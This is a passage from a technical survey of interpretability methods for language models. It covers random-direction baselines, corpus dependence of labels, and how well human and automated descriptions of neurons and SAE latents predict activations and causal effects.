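The composition of the corpus matters even more. If the researcher leaves out the football reports, recipes fill 98% of the top ten. If the researcher adds 50 sentences of chess commentary centred at (4, 7), these take about eight of the ten places, although they make up 1% of the corpus. The same direction gets the label "football", "recipes" or "chess" depending on the corpus, much as neuron 221 got three descriptions in three corpora.

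In the model, all clusters have the same spread, which is a simplification. If their spreads differ, the cluster with the largest spread along v will dominate the top ten in a large enough corpus, even if another cluster's centre is further along v. The top examples would still share a theme, but it would be the theme of the more spread-out cluster.

The argument mostly fails without clusters. If the vectors form a single round cloud in 768 dimensions, two vectors that both lie three standard deviations out along v agree in that one dimension and are unrelated in the other 767. Their cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) is only about 9 / (9 + 767), or 0.01, so their sentences would look almost as unrelated as two chosen at random. In ten dimensions, the similarity would be 0.5. A theme among the top examples of a random direction therefore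 requires activations that are clustered or that vary in only a few dimensions.

Current models have a lot of such structure. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) estimated the effective number of dimensions in three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using samples of 240 texts. At ordinary text positions, the estimates ranged from about 27 to 97, out of several thousand coordinates. In a round cloud with that many dimensions, the cosine similarity would be between 0.09 and 0.26, which is noticeable but modest. Clusters probably contribute more. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divided the activation spaces of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into up to 32,000 regions. Some were narrow, such as one for the word "National", and others covered broad themes, such as films. Human and automated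 annotators who read 25 passages from a region rarely chose the option "no pattern". Gemma's regions mostly followed particular tokens, while Llama's mostly followed topics. If the geometric account is right, random directions should tend to look like word detectors in Gemma and topic detectors in Llama.

Random directions drawn to match the covariance of the activations can nearly all line up with a single coordinate. Reblitz-Richardson found that one coordinate holds 59% of the variance in the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B, and one holds 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. The 95th percentile of the absolute cosine similarity between pairs of directions drawn this way was 0.995 in Qwen and 0.90 in Llama. Thirty-three such directions would return much the same top sentences, or the same two sets if their signs differ, so a base rate computed from them would rest on one or two independent cases. Reblitz-Richardson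 recommends rescaling every coordinate to equal variance before drawing the directions.

### Corpus dependence in newer models

Researchers have not repeated the full BERT comparison on the largest current models, but several recent experiments test parts of it. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, started from directions whose meaning they knew. They computed a direction in Qwen3.6-27B for each of 334 concepts by subtracting the average activation of 48 texts without the concept from that of 48 texts with it. They then searched 10 million tokens of web text for the eight passages that best matched each direction. A language model read the passages and chose the concept from ten candidates.

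The judge chose correctly for 61% of the directions, compared with 10% for guessing. It was right 99% of the time when the passages were new texts that really expressed the concept, so it could recognize the concepts when they were present. For more than a third of the directions, the best passages in the corpus apparently didn't show what the direction stood for. This is the reverse of the error in the BERT study, where readers found meaning in directions that had none. Both errors can arise because a search returns the best passages available, even if the corpus contains no good examples of the concept. A larger corpus would probably help, since the match between passages and directions improved steadily as the researchers searched more text.

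De Schamphelaere and colleagues also trained a language model to write passages that match a given direction. With eight of its passages, the judge identified 96% of the concepts. This method doesn't depend on a particular corpus, but the model writes fluently and might produce eight passages with a common theme for a random direction too. Measuring the method's base rate would require showing readers the passages it writes for random directions.

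In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested whether published labels for SAE latents hold in other languages. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, and the SAEs were for Gemma-3-27B. Karne selected latents that had labels describing content and were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Those latents should also respond to that content in Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. The table gives the share of cases in which the latent was inactive at layer 53, the deepest of the four layers tested.

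| Version of the sentence | Latent inactive |
|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 7.3% |
| Russian translation | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 34.6% |

The two Serbian versions differ only in their letters, so meaning can't explain why latents respond differently to them. One latent labeled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a visually impaired skier in the other versions but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The latents do follow their concepts across two quite different languages, so their labels are not illusions like those in BERT. But the labels are too broad, and a researcher who reads only English examples can't notice this. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that automated scores for the same latents also change between corpora.

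A label can also miss much of what a latent responds to. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested a model on chosen tokens in short, controlled contexts instead of relying on corpus examples. It found that one latent responded to words for location in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, a pattern that none of the examples on Neuronpedia showed. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a latent labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" that responded to "cup of poison" but not to the word "coffee" on its own.

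The choice of corpus can mislead researchers even when they compare two corpora. To find latents for reasoning, they often look for those that are much more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, suspected that many of these latents respond to phrases common in worked solutions. They took the 100 strongest candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the tokens that most activate each latent into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the candidates became measurably more active, including those with only small effects. In the 14 main combinations, between 23 and 66 of the 100 candidates showed a large effect.

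Ma and colleagues then used a language model to examine 248 of the remaining candidates. The model proposed what each latent might detect, wrote text without reasoning that should activate it, and paraphrased reasoning text in ways that should not. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The criteria were strict, and the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so some latents with well-established meanings might also fail. Even so, the token insertions show that contrasting two corpora can pick out a habit of phrasing as easily as the ability a researcher hoped to find.

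## Human ratings of neurons and learned features, from strongest to weakest activations

The BERT annotators found a pattern in about four out of five sets of top sentences, both for neurons, which were coordinates of the residual stream, and for random directions. Other researchers have rated MLP neurons and directions learned from the activations, such as SAE latents. Four of these studies didn't include random directions, so they provide no base rate. Three of the four also examined weaker activations. A unit with a clear theme in its top examples can behave quite differently there.

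### Two minutes per neuron

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether a change of architecture makes neurons easier to interpret. They replaced the usual nonlinearity in the MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns the entries of x into positive weights that sum to 1, with most of the weight on the largest entries. Large entries therefore suppress small ones, so that (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A vector spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This should make the network more likely to represent each concept with its own neuron.

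Elhage and colleagues compared ordinary and SoLU transformers at five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers. They took 60 random neurons from each model and shuffled them, and some of the researchers rated them without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, the raters had one to two minutes to look at about 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, with the activating tokens highlighted. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

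| Size of model | Ordinary neurons judged interpretable | SoLU neurons judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The difference in the smaller models is too large to be due to chance. At 64 layers, the difference is about 25 neurons versus 20, which could easily be due to chance.

The comparison between the two models is more reliable than the absolute percentages. The ratings were blind, so a strict or lenient rater treats both models alike. But the pass rate for ordinary neurons depends heavily on the rater. One of the three raters accepted only about 20% of them, while the other two accepted about 40%. The strict rater was less willing to ignore weak activations.

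The SoLU raters had to find one rule that covered most of the highlighted tokens, whereas the BERT annotators only had to see a pattern in ten sentences. The lower pass rate, 35% compared with 80% for BERT neurons, therefore doesn't mean that MLP neurons are less meaningful. Random directions might have scored much lower than 35% under the stricter rule, or about the same.

Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to their paper that top examples show only whether a neuron has a single meaning when it is strongly active. Further experiments had made them doubt that this says much about its weaker activations, especially in models designed to have clean strong activations, such as SoLU models. Their own results suggest the same problem. On its own, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after it removed this loss in performance, and the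 researchers suspect this was partly because the step scaled the suppressed activations back up for later layers to use. The network could then store additional concepts in weak activations, where a rater of top examples wouldn't see them.

### Ratings at eleven levels of activation

Bricken and colleagues designed their ratings to avoid this weakness. They divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from all of them. One of the researchers did the rating blind. He formed an interpretation of the unit from the examples and from the tokens that the unit makes the model more likely to predict next, then scored each interval separately.

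| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the predicted tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| Whether predicted tokens that don't fit have clearly different effect sizes from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14 rather than 15, because raters can give the single point only when some predicted tokens don't fit, and in that case the line above it can't get full marks.

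A human rater scored 412 activation intervals from 162 neurons and SAE latents in a one-layer transformer. The median score for latents was 12, and Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, the score for cases where the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. Strong activations fitted the interpretations better than weak ones did.

A lenient rater would not easily explain a 12-point gap on a 14-point scale, and the many zeros show that units can fail this test. But only one person rated the units, and he may sometimes have guessed which were neurons, because neurons are usually active on far more tokens than latents are. The sample also excluded the 460 of 4,096 latents that were never or almost never active. The researchers did not report rubric scores for their null, the SAE trained on shuffled weights. If superposition is the main reason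 neurons scored badly, random directions in the same layer should score badly too, since they also overlap with several concepts.

### Finding the passage that doesn't belong

A rubric score depends on the rater's standards. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used a task with right and wrong answers, much like the image-choice task for vision models. It works as follows:

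1. Sort all the passages that activate a latent by strength and divide them into ten equal groups, called deciles.
2. Pick one decile at random and take four passages of 32 tokens from it, with the activating tokens highlighted.
3. Add an intruder, which is a passage that activates other latents but not this one. Highlight random tokens in it, about as many as in the other passages.
4. Show all five passages and have a person or a language model pick the intruder.

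Guessing gives 20% accuracy. Nobody has to put the latent's meaning into words, so a latent can score well even if its theme is hard to describe.

Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from four SAEs, which they had trained on the MLP outputs of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% on the deciles with the highest activations. If they either recognised the intruder or guessed blindly, they recognised it in about 56% of cases overall (0.56 + 0.44 × 0.2 = 0.65) and about 73% in those deciles. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. The scores for single latents are rough because most come from only 10 to 20 attempts.

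Language models can replace people in this task fairly well. Across the 56 latents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.85 with human accuracy. Claude mostly scored lower than the humans, so it apparently wasn't relying on patterns that people can't see. Scores based on written descriptions agreed less well with the human results. Their ordinary correlations were 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection, compared with 0.84 for Claude on the intruder task.

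In a variant of the task, all five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different decile. If latents switched on for just one concept, the odd passage would be impossible to spot and accuracy would stay near chance, or 20%. Llama 3.1 70B reached 51% when four passages came from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, so for many latents the weakest activating passages look noticeably different from the strongest. With four weak passages and one strong one, accuracy fell to about 13%, probably because the strong passage shows the theme most clearly and so looks least like an intruder.

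Paulo and Belrose did not test neurons or random directions, on which accuracy could be much higher than the 20% expected by chance. If the strongest activations of a random direction come mainly from one cluster of similar texts, an intruder from elsewhere would be easy to spot. It should be harder to spot at moderate activations, where clusters mix. The results for weak deciles are therefore better evidence that latents are special than the 78% accuracy for strong deciles. The most interpretable latents stayed above 75% even in their weakest deciles, partly because they were grouped by their average accuracy over all deciles.

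### Labels tested with new sentences

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) rated directions from independent component analysis (ICA), an older method that needs no SAE. ICA rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, then looks for directions along which their distribution is least like a bell curve. These directions, which Liu and Han call components, typically have values near zero on most tokens and extreme values on a few.

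The sample contained 50 randomly chosen components from each of three models (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base). An expert annotator studied the examples that activated each component most strongly and, when the pattern was unclear, also examples with moderate and near-zero activations. The annotator then proposed a label, wrote sentences that should and shouldn't activate the component, and revised the label until it matched the results.

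| Annotator's confidence in the label | Components |
|---|---|
| High | 127 |
| Medium | 8 |
| Low | 7 |
| No clear label | 8 |

So 142 of the 150 components, or 95%, received a label. More than half of the labels concerned single words or short phrases.

The new sentences make this test stricter than reading top examples. One component, labelled "After", had a strength of 22.4 on "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", but only 1.0 with "when" in place of "after". Another component, initially labelled "Scientific research, citation", responded strongly to references in the usual bibliographic format but only weakly to a sentence that mentioned "Smith and Lee (2021)". A second expert narrowed the label to the full stop at the end of a reference's title.

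That expert checked all 127 high-confidence labels with new pairs of sentences and judged 121 supported, 6 partly supported and none wrong. The expert knew each label and chose the sentences, which weakens this evidence. Mixing in some components with swapped labels would have shown whether the expert rejects wrong labels.

Liu and Han compared ICA components with SAE latents in several ways, but compared ICA components with random directions only on excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and large when a few inputs have extreme values. Random directions were close to zero, SAE directions were higher and ICA components were highest. This shows that ICA finds statistically unusual directions, but it doesn't show that a person would fail to label a random direction. The top examples of a random direction can share a theme even if its activations follow a bell curve, because many separate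 clusters can combine to form a bell curve.

Testing an SAE latent on new sentences can also correct its label. Neuronpedia described a Gemma latent as responding to positive affirmations and encouragement. Liu and Han found that its activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman passionate about books, travel, beauty and cheese. When they changed the woman to a man, the activation fell to 77.0, and for a man passionate about cars, football and video games it was 40.75. All three sentences are equally positive, so encouragement can't explain the differences. Liu and Han suggest that the latent responds partly to gender.

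### Two errors in one latent

A label such as "Arabic script" implies that the unit is active on all Arabic text and only on Arabic text. The label's precision is the share of active tokens that are Arabic, and the unit's sensitivity is the share of Arabic tokens on which it is active. Top examples can make both look close to 100% when neither is.

Bricken and colleagues studied an Arabic-script latent in detail because software can easily recognise Arabic characters. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises to 98% when the activation is above 5 and falls to 25% when the latent is barely active. The latent is also inactive on some Arabic text, including five instances of the prefix "al-" ("the") in one set of random examples.

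The next table shows both errors in a made-up sample of one million tokens, 1,300 of them Arabic. The shares of 98%, 25% and 81% are real, and the other numbers are invented to fit them.

| Activation of the latent | Tokens | Arabic | Not Arabic | Share Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 400 | 392 | 8 | 98% |
| Moderate | 400 | 368 | 32 | 92% |
| Barely active | 200 | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| All active tokens | 1,000 | 810 | 190 | 81% |
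| Inactive | 999,000 | 490 | 998,510 | 0.05% |

Precision is 810 / 1,000, or 81%, and sensitivity is 810 / 1,300, or 62%. A rater who reads 20 passages from the top row would typically find 19 or 20 in Arabic. The rater couldn't tell from those passages that 190 of the active tokens aren't Arabic, or that the latent is inactive on 490 Arabic tokens.

Low precision and low sensitivity need different checks. Sampling from all levels of activation, as Bricken and colleagues did, reveals low precision, because most of the 190 exceptions are in the "barely active" row. It can't reveal low sensitivity, because the latent is inactive on all 490 missed tokens. To find those tokens, a researcher has to start from Arabic text and check whether the latent is active. Elhage and colleagues had warned of this gap in their SoLU ratings, where raters saw text without strong activations only if it was in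 the same snippet as a strong activation.

Low precision at weak activations often matters little. In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. If the mean activations in the top three rows were 7, 3 and 0.5, Arabic tokens would account for 94% of the latent's total activation, although they are 81% of its active tokens. Even when the latent is barely active, the token is about 190 times as likely to be Arabic as a random token. But a researcher who treats any activation as a sign of Arabic would be wrong about one time in five.

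Low sensitivity can come from the label or from the latent. A different latent responded to the five missed prefixes, so a label such as "Arabic script, except the prefix al-" would have correctly predicted the misses. But if a latent misses passages for no recognisable reason, no short label can predict which ones it will miss.

### How often latents miss passages that fit

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures sensitivity without a label, so that a bad label can't lower a good latent's score. GPT-4.1-mini is shown 15 short passages that activate a latent and writes 10 new ones with the same properties. If all the examples mention watermelons, for instance, the new ones should too. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it.

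They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 2,061 latents they analysed, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test. Among these highly interpretable latents, 82 (about 6%) had poor sensitivity, responding to half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. But the correlation between the interpretability score and sensitivity was only 0.24, so a high score doesn't rule out poor sensitivity. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne wrongly cite the study as finding poor sensitivity in the majority of interpretable latents.

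To check whether the new passages were just bad imitations, people rated 62 that had failed to activate their latent. These were mixed with real activating passages and passages written for other latents, and the raters didn't know which was which. They rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the latent's examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. They rated every passage written for another latent as unrelated or only weakly related. Most of the failures therefore seem to be cases where the latent didn't activate on text that closely resembled its examples.

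The 6% applies only to latents that passed two filters. Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens, and those that often stopped activating when the researchers shortened their passages. These filters removed about four in five sampled latents. The excluded latents, which are rare or depend on long contexts, could have higher or lower sensitivity. Larger SAEs had lower mean sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general latent such as "maths" stays inactive because a more specific one, such as "algebra", activates instead.

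In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases instead of new passages. They studied TopK SAEs, which set all but the k highest-scoring latents to zero on each input. They counted a latent as rare if it was active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, and as common if it was active on at least half. Their GPT-2 SAEs had between 3,072 and 12,288 latents, with a larger k for larger SAEs. The table shows how often a latent that was active on the original text stayed active on the paraphrase.

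| Latents | Smallest SAE | Largest SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 65.0% | 58.5% |
| Common | 99.8% | 95.6% |

When a further experiment varied size and k separately, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the figure for rare latents by 14.8 percentage points, while size made little difference. With a larger k, more latents score close to the cutoff, and a slight change of wording can push them below it. Active latents closest to the cutoff became inactive in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. A latent that barely exceeds the cutoff is therefore poor evidence about the meaning of a text.

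The two studies disagree about the cause. Tian and colleagues found that larger SAEs had lower sensitivity and that, at a given size, SAEs with more active latents had higher sensitivity. Huang and colleagues found that size had almost no effect and that having more active latents was harmful. Differences between their tests might explain this. A paraphrase can remove the word that a latent detects, whereas a new passage modelled on the latent's examples should keep it. Huang and colleagues also reported rare and common latents separately, while Tian and colleagues averaged over all that passed their filters. Neither study measured a null. Tian and colleagues suggest testing neurons with a threshold, and testing random directions the same way would provide a base rate.

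### Descriptions that cover the weak activations

People who know about weak activations can account for them, but their descriptions may then score worse. Parkhamchuk and Payne had interpretability researchers describe 27 latents of Gemma 2 2B using all of Neuronpedia's tools, including tests on their own sentences. A standard automated pipeline described the same latents from activating examples. A language model then scored both sets by detection. The human descriptions averaged 58%, and the automated ones 85%.

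In one case, the human description covered "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", as well as "to" in "to date". It scored 59%, while the automated description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the human descriptions are more accurate, but that the scorer handles their qualifications poorly. They report that top examples often look clean, while the weaker activations, which make up over 98% of the total, are much noisier. The human descriptions could also be worse, since the main evidence for their accuracy is the researchers' own judgement. Measuring precision and sensitivity separately for both sets of descriptions would show which explanation is right.

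## Automated scores for neurons and random directions in GPT-2 and Pythia

Most of the human studies of language models left out random directions, but automated scoring made them easier to include. Two 2023 studies, one of GPT-2 XL and one of Pythia-70M, scored random directions the same way as other units.

### Descriptions of every neuron in GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons and predict their activations. For each token, GPT-4 assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and the prediction is the weighted average. If it puts 50% on 0, 30% on 5 and 20% on 10, the predicted activation is 3.5.

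Most descriptions predicted very little. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports a mean simulation score of 0.15, with lower scores in deeper layers. The square of a score is the share of a neuron's variation that the predictions explain after the best linear rescaling, so a description that scores 0.15 explains about 2% and one that scores 0.8 explains 64%.

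Descriptions written by people averaged only 0.18, according to *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI"), a set of lecture slides from National Taiwan University, so poor writing by GPT-4 is not the main reason for the low scores. Either GPT-4 can't turn good descriptions into good predictions, or most neurons have no good short description. OpenAI acknowledged that a neuron might represent many concepts, or a single concept that people have no word for.

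The share of neurons that count as interpretable depends on the score required. Well under 1% score 0.8 or higher, and OpenAI called most of those "not very interesting". *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) labelled neurons "interpretable" if they scored above 0.35. At that level, the description may explain as little as 12% of the variation.

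Scores also depend on the examples given to the explainer. For GPT-2, adding weaker activations to the examples lowered the scores. Paulo and colleagues found the opposite for SAE latents, where descriptions based on the whole range of activation had a median fuzzing score of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for descriptions based on top examples. The results probably differ because a description written from top examples does best on a test made of top examples. A top-and-random set contains many top passages, whereas Paulo and colleagues also drew their test passages equally from all ten deciles of activation.

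### Neurons, random directions and optimised directions

For layer 10, Bills and colleagues compared the neurons with random directions, and with directions that they had optimised to be easy to explain.

| Units in layer 10 | Mean top-and-random score |
|---|---|
| Random directions | about 0.06 |
| Neurons | 0.147 |
| Optimised directions | 0.718 |

In this layer, neurons inside the MLP score higher than random directions, a question the BERT experiment left open. The advantage is small in absolute terms, since a typical neuron's description explains only a few percent of the neuron's variation.

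Random directions score close to zero here, although annotators found a pattern in 82% of them in BERT. The two results are compatible because a random direction can have ten top sentences about football even if "football" doesn't predict how its activation varies from token to token. The BERT annotators only had to notice the shared topic. They also looked at the residual stream instead of an MLP layer.

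The mean scores don't give a base rate for any pass mark. If no scores were negative, a mean of 0.06 would allow up to about 7% of random directions to score 0.8 or higher. Fewer than 1% of all GPT-2 neurons reach that score, so the means alone can't show that neurons pass more often than random directions. To show that, researchers would need to publish the full distribution of scores for random directions.

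The optimised directions come from a search that alternates between two steps, which Atkinson and Feucht describe:

1. Start from a random direction, have GPT-4 describe it, and predict its activations from the description.
2. Keep those predictions fixed and adjust the direction so that its true activations correlate better with them. Then describe the new direction and repeat.

The average result scored higher than about 98.5% of the neurons. Normally a researcher looks for a description that fits a given unit. Here the unit also changes to fit the description, which makes a high score much easier to get.

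If the first description is "words for animals", step 2 amounts to a linear regression that predicts "animal" from the layer's 6,400 coordinates. The regression will succeed for any property that a weighted sum of the coordinates can pick out, even if the network never uses that property. A layer this wide probably contains directions that pick out many properties, including some that nobody would consider concepts of the network.

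A search that fits and tests a direction on the same text can produce a high score even when the predictions are pure noise. A full regression in d dimensions would then find a direction whose expected squared correlation with the predictions is about d/N, where N is the number of tokens used for fitting. With 6,400 coordinates and 12,800 tokens (200 passages of 64 tokens), that gives a correlation of about √0.5, or 0.71. On new text, the same direction would score about 0. A short search would overfit less than a full regression, but optimised directions still need testing on separate text.

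Scoring the optimised directions on separate text removes overfitting, but the researchers still chose these directions for their scores, so the scores can't be evidence that the directions have a special role in the network. SAE latents don't have this problem, because SAE training never involves descriptions. The optimised directions do show that GPT-4 can describe and simulate some units in this layer well, so its limits as a scorer don't fully explain the low scores of neurons.

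### Testing the best descriptions on new sentences

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 GPT-2 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the description. They checked the results by hand and removed wrong or ambiguous sentences.

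On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the phrases that activated them fitted those descriptions. The first figure is sensitivity and the second is precision, in the terms used above for the Arabic-script latent. Huang, Geiger and colleagues call the first precision and the second recall, because they treat the description as a prediction about the neuron. A neuron described as "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping, but did respond to part of a sentence about Philadelphia.

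The test counts any activation above zero, which partly explains the low precision. A neuron that responds strongly to weekdays and faintly to many other words would score low on precision, even if the faint responses hardly affect the model. The missed phrases are harder to explain this way, because a neuron with an accurate description should respond at least weakly to most phrases that fit.

A made-up example from the same paper shows why the simulation score doesn't catch such misses. A neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top passages all contain "2000", so they fit the description. The error can affect the score only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If 0.1% of passages in the corpus contain "2001", the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the description would almost always get a perfect score even though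 half of it is wrong.

Among the 300 neurons, those with higher simulation scores didn't have better results on the new sentences (the correlation was −0.1). But all of them had scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations are hard to detect in such a narrow range. The descriptions still did far better than chance. Their F1 score, which combines the two error rates by taking the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for descriptions paired with random neurons.

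They then fitted a weighted sum of several neurons to each description, much as the search in layer 10 fits a direction. F1 rose to 0.69 with 16 random neurons, compared with 0.73 for 16 neurons with similar descriptions and 0.56 for the single neuron that the description came from. Part of the rise may come from how F1 is calculated, since always answering "yes" on a balanced test set scores 0.67. Even so, a good fit to a description is weak evidence about the neurons involved if random neurons fit it nearly as well.

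### Whether a described neuron affects the output

A neuron can respond to years without influencing what the model writes about them. To test for influence, Huang, Geiger and colleagues copied activations from one input to another. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If the model uses a neuron to represent the year, replacing that neuron's activation with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

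They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which cover about 27% of the descriptions. In each layer, they replaced the activations of a growing share of neurons, chosen by their description scores for the concept, by how well their activations tracked the concept, or at random. Neurons chosen by description did about as well as random ones on most tasks. They did better than random ones only for numbers, where they still did much worse than the neurons whose activations tracked the concept.

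The described neurons mostly have no more causal influence than these random neurons. Some of the descriptions may still be true. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, and even the best selection method needed hundreds of neurons. If a layer spreads a concept over that many neurons, even a perfectly described neuron might have too little influence to measure.

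Bills and colleagues had found a milder version of the same problem. They replaced a neuron's activations with GPT-4's predictions and measured how much the model's output changed. A score of 1 means the output stayed the same, and 0 means the predictions did no better than the neuron's average activation. Where the simulation score was 0.9, the replacement score averaged only 0.6 on top-and-random text and 0.3 on random text. Predictions that correlate well with a neuron's activations can therefore miss much of the neuron's effect on the output for ordinary text.

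### SAE latents against four alternatives in Pythia

Cunningham and colleagues used the same kind of score to compare SAE latents with other units in the residual stream of Pythia-70M. They scored 150 units of each type:

- latents from an SAE with twice as many latents as the residual stream has coordinates
- single coordinates of the residual stream
- random directions
- directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most
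- directions from ICA

For coordinates and random directions, they set negative activations to zero, since a latent's activation is never negative.

The latents scored far higher than everything else in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. They were about level with ICA by layer 4 and had almost no advantage over any alternative in the final layer. Coordinates did no better than random directions, which matches the tie between them in BERT's residual stream.

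Cunningham and colleagues suggest that latents in later layers may represent more complicated things, or may be better described by their effects on the output than by the text that activates them. For example, one latent in the last layer mainly promotes closing brackets, and a scorer given only the input may assess it poorly. In Gemma 2 9B, however, Paulo and colleagues found the lowest latent scores in the earliest layers and roughly constant scores after that. They used detection and fuzzing on a much larger model, so the difference could come from either the test or the model.

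The size of the SAE made little difference to the scores in Pythia. Individual latents from an SAE with fewer latents than the layer has coordinates scored about as well as those from larger SAEs. The smaller SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately, so a high average score doesn't show that the latents capture most of what a layer represents.

The group also applied the method to Pythia's MLP layers, where neurons are a more natural comparison than coordinates of the residual stream. Many latents scored higher than the neurons, but in the middle and later layers a large share of latents never became active. An SAE with twice as many latents as neurons could have fewer than half of its latents active enough to score. Averages over the active latents don't account for the inactive ones.

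In preliminary experiments on one MLP layer, roughly the first 30 of 2,048 PCA components were highly interpretable, but later ones were no better than neurons. Testing only the first 150 therefore overstates how interpretable PCA components are overall. Random directions have no such order, so any 150 are equally representative.

### High scores from units that stay active

In the preliminary experiments on layer 2 of the residual stream, single coordinates scored as high as SAE latents, and higher than random directions, on sets that combined top and random passages. Puzzlingly, when the researchers scored top passages and random passages separately, the latents scored higher than every alternative on both.

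The researchers traced this to coordinates that stay active through an entire passage. Some had high activations throughout passages made up mostly of numbers. The description "numeric values, sequences, and lists" was enough to tell those passages from random ones, but it explained almost none of the variation within a passage. A simulation score on a mixed set of passages depends on both kinds of prediction, and for these coordinates nearly all of the score came from telling the passages apart.

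A made-up example with two four-token passages shows how large the effect can be. The scorer recognises the topic of the top passage and predicts 8 for each of its tokens, and 0 for each token in the random passage.

| Unit | Activations in the top passage | Activations in the random passage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate that stays active | 6, 10, 8, 8 | 0, 2, 1, 1 | 0.95 |
| Latent active on one token | 0, 0, 10, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.38 |

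For both units, the scorer has identified only the topic of the passage. That is enough for the coordinate to score 0.95, because its activation changes mainly between passages. A high score for the latent requires a description that picks out the right token. A comparison on top-and-random sets can therefore favour units that respond to a broad topic, and the researchers warned that such scores can be very misleading.

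In the published comparison, the latents beat the coordinates on top-and-random sets, and the coordinates no longer beat random directions. The preliminary SAE was among the first the group tested, so weak training may have contributed to the earlier tie. Cunningham and colleagues also repeated the comparison using only random passages. All scores fell considerably, but the latents stayed ahead, especially in early layers. The random-only scores probably understate the latents' lead, because latents are rarely active.

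### Giving random directions a threshold

SAE latents have an advantage over random directions that doesn't depend on which direction they use. The encoder's bias is nearly always negative, so it acts as a threshold that removes weak projections. Without such a threshold, a random direction is active on a large share of tokens, and much of that activity may be noise that no description could predict.

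To test this explanation, the researchers gave random directions in an MLP layer a threshold of proportionate size. The directions' top-and-random scores didn't noticeably improve. Latents without their thresholds still scored higher than random directions and neurons. The latents' directions must therefore account for much of their lead on this test.

Without the threshold, latents were almost useless for predicting variation in random passages, presumably because most activations in such passages are weak and noisy. In the published study, Cunningham and colleagues ran a related control on PCA and ICA, allowing only a fixed number of components to be active on each token, equal to the average number of active latents. This closed only a small part of the gap.

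### Neurons in newer models

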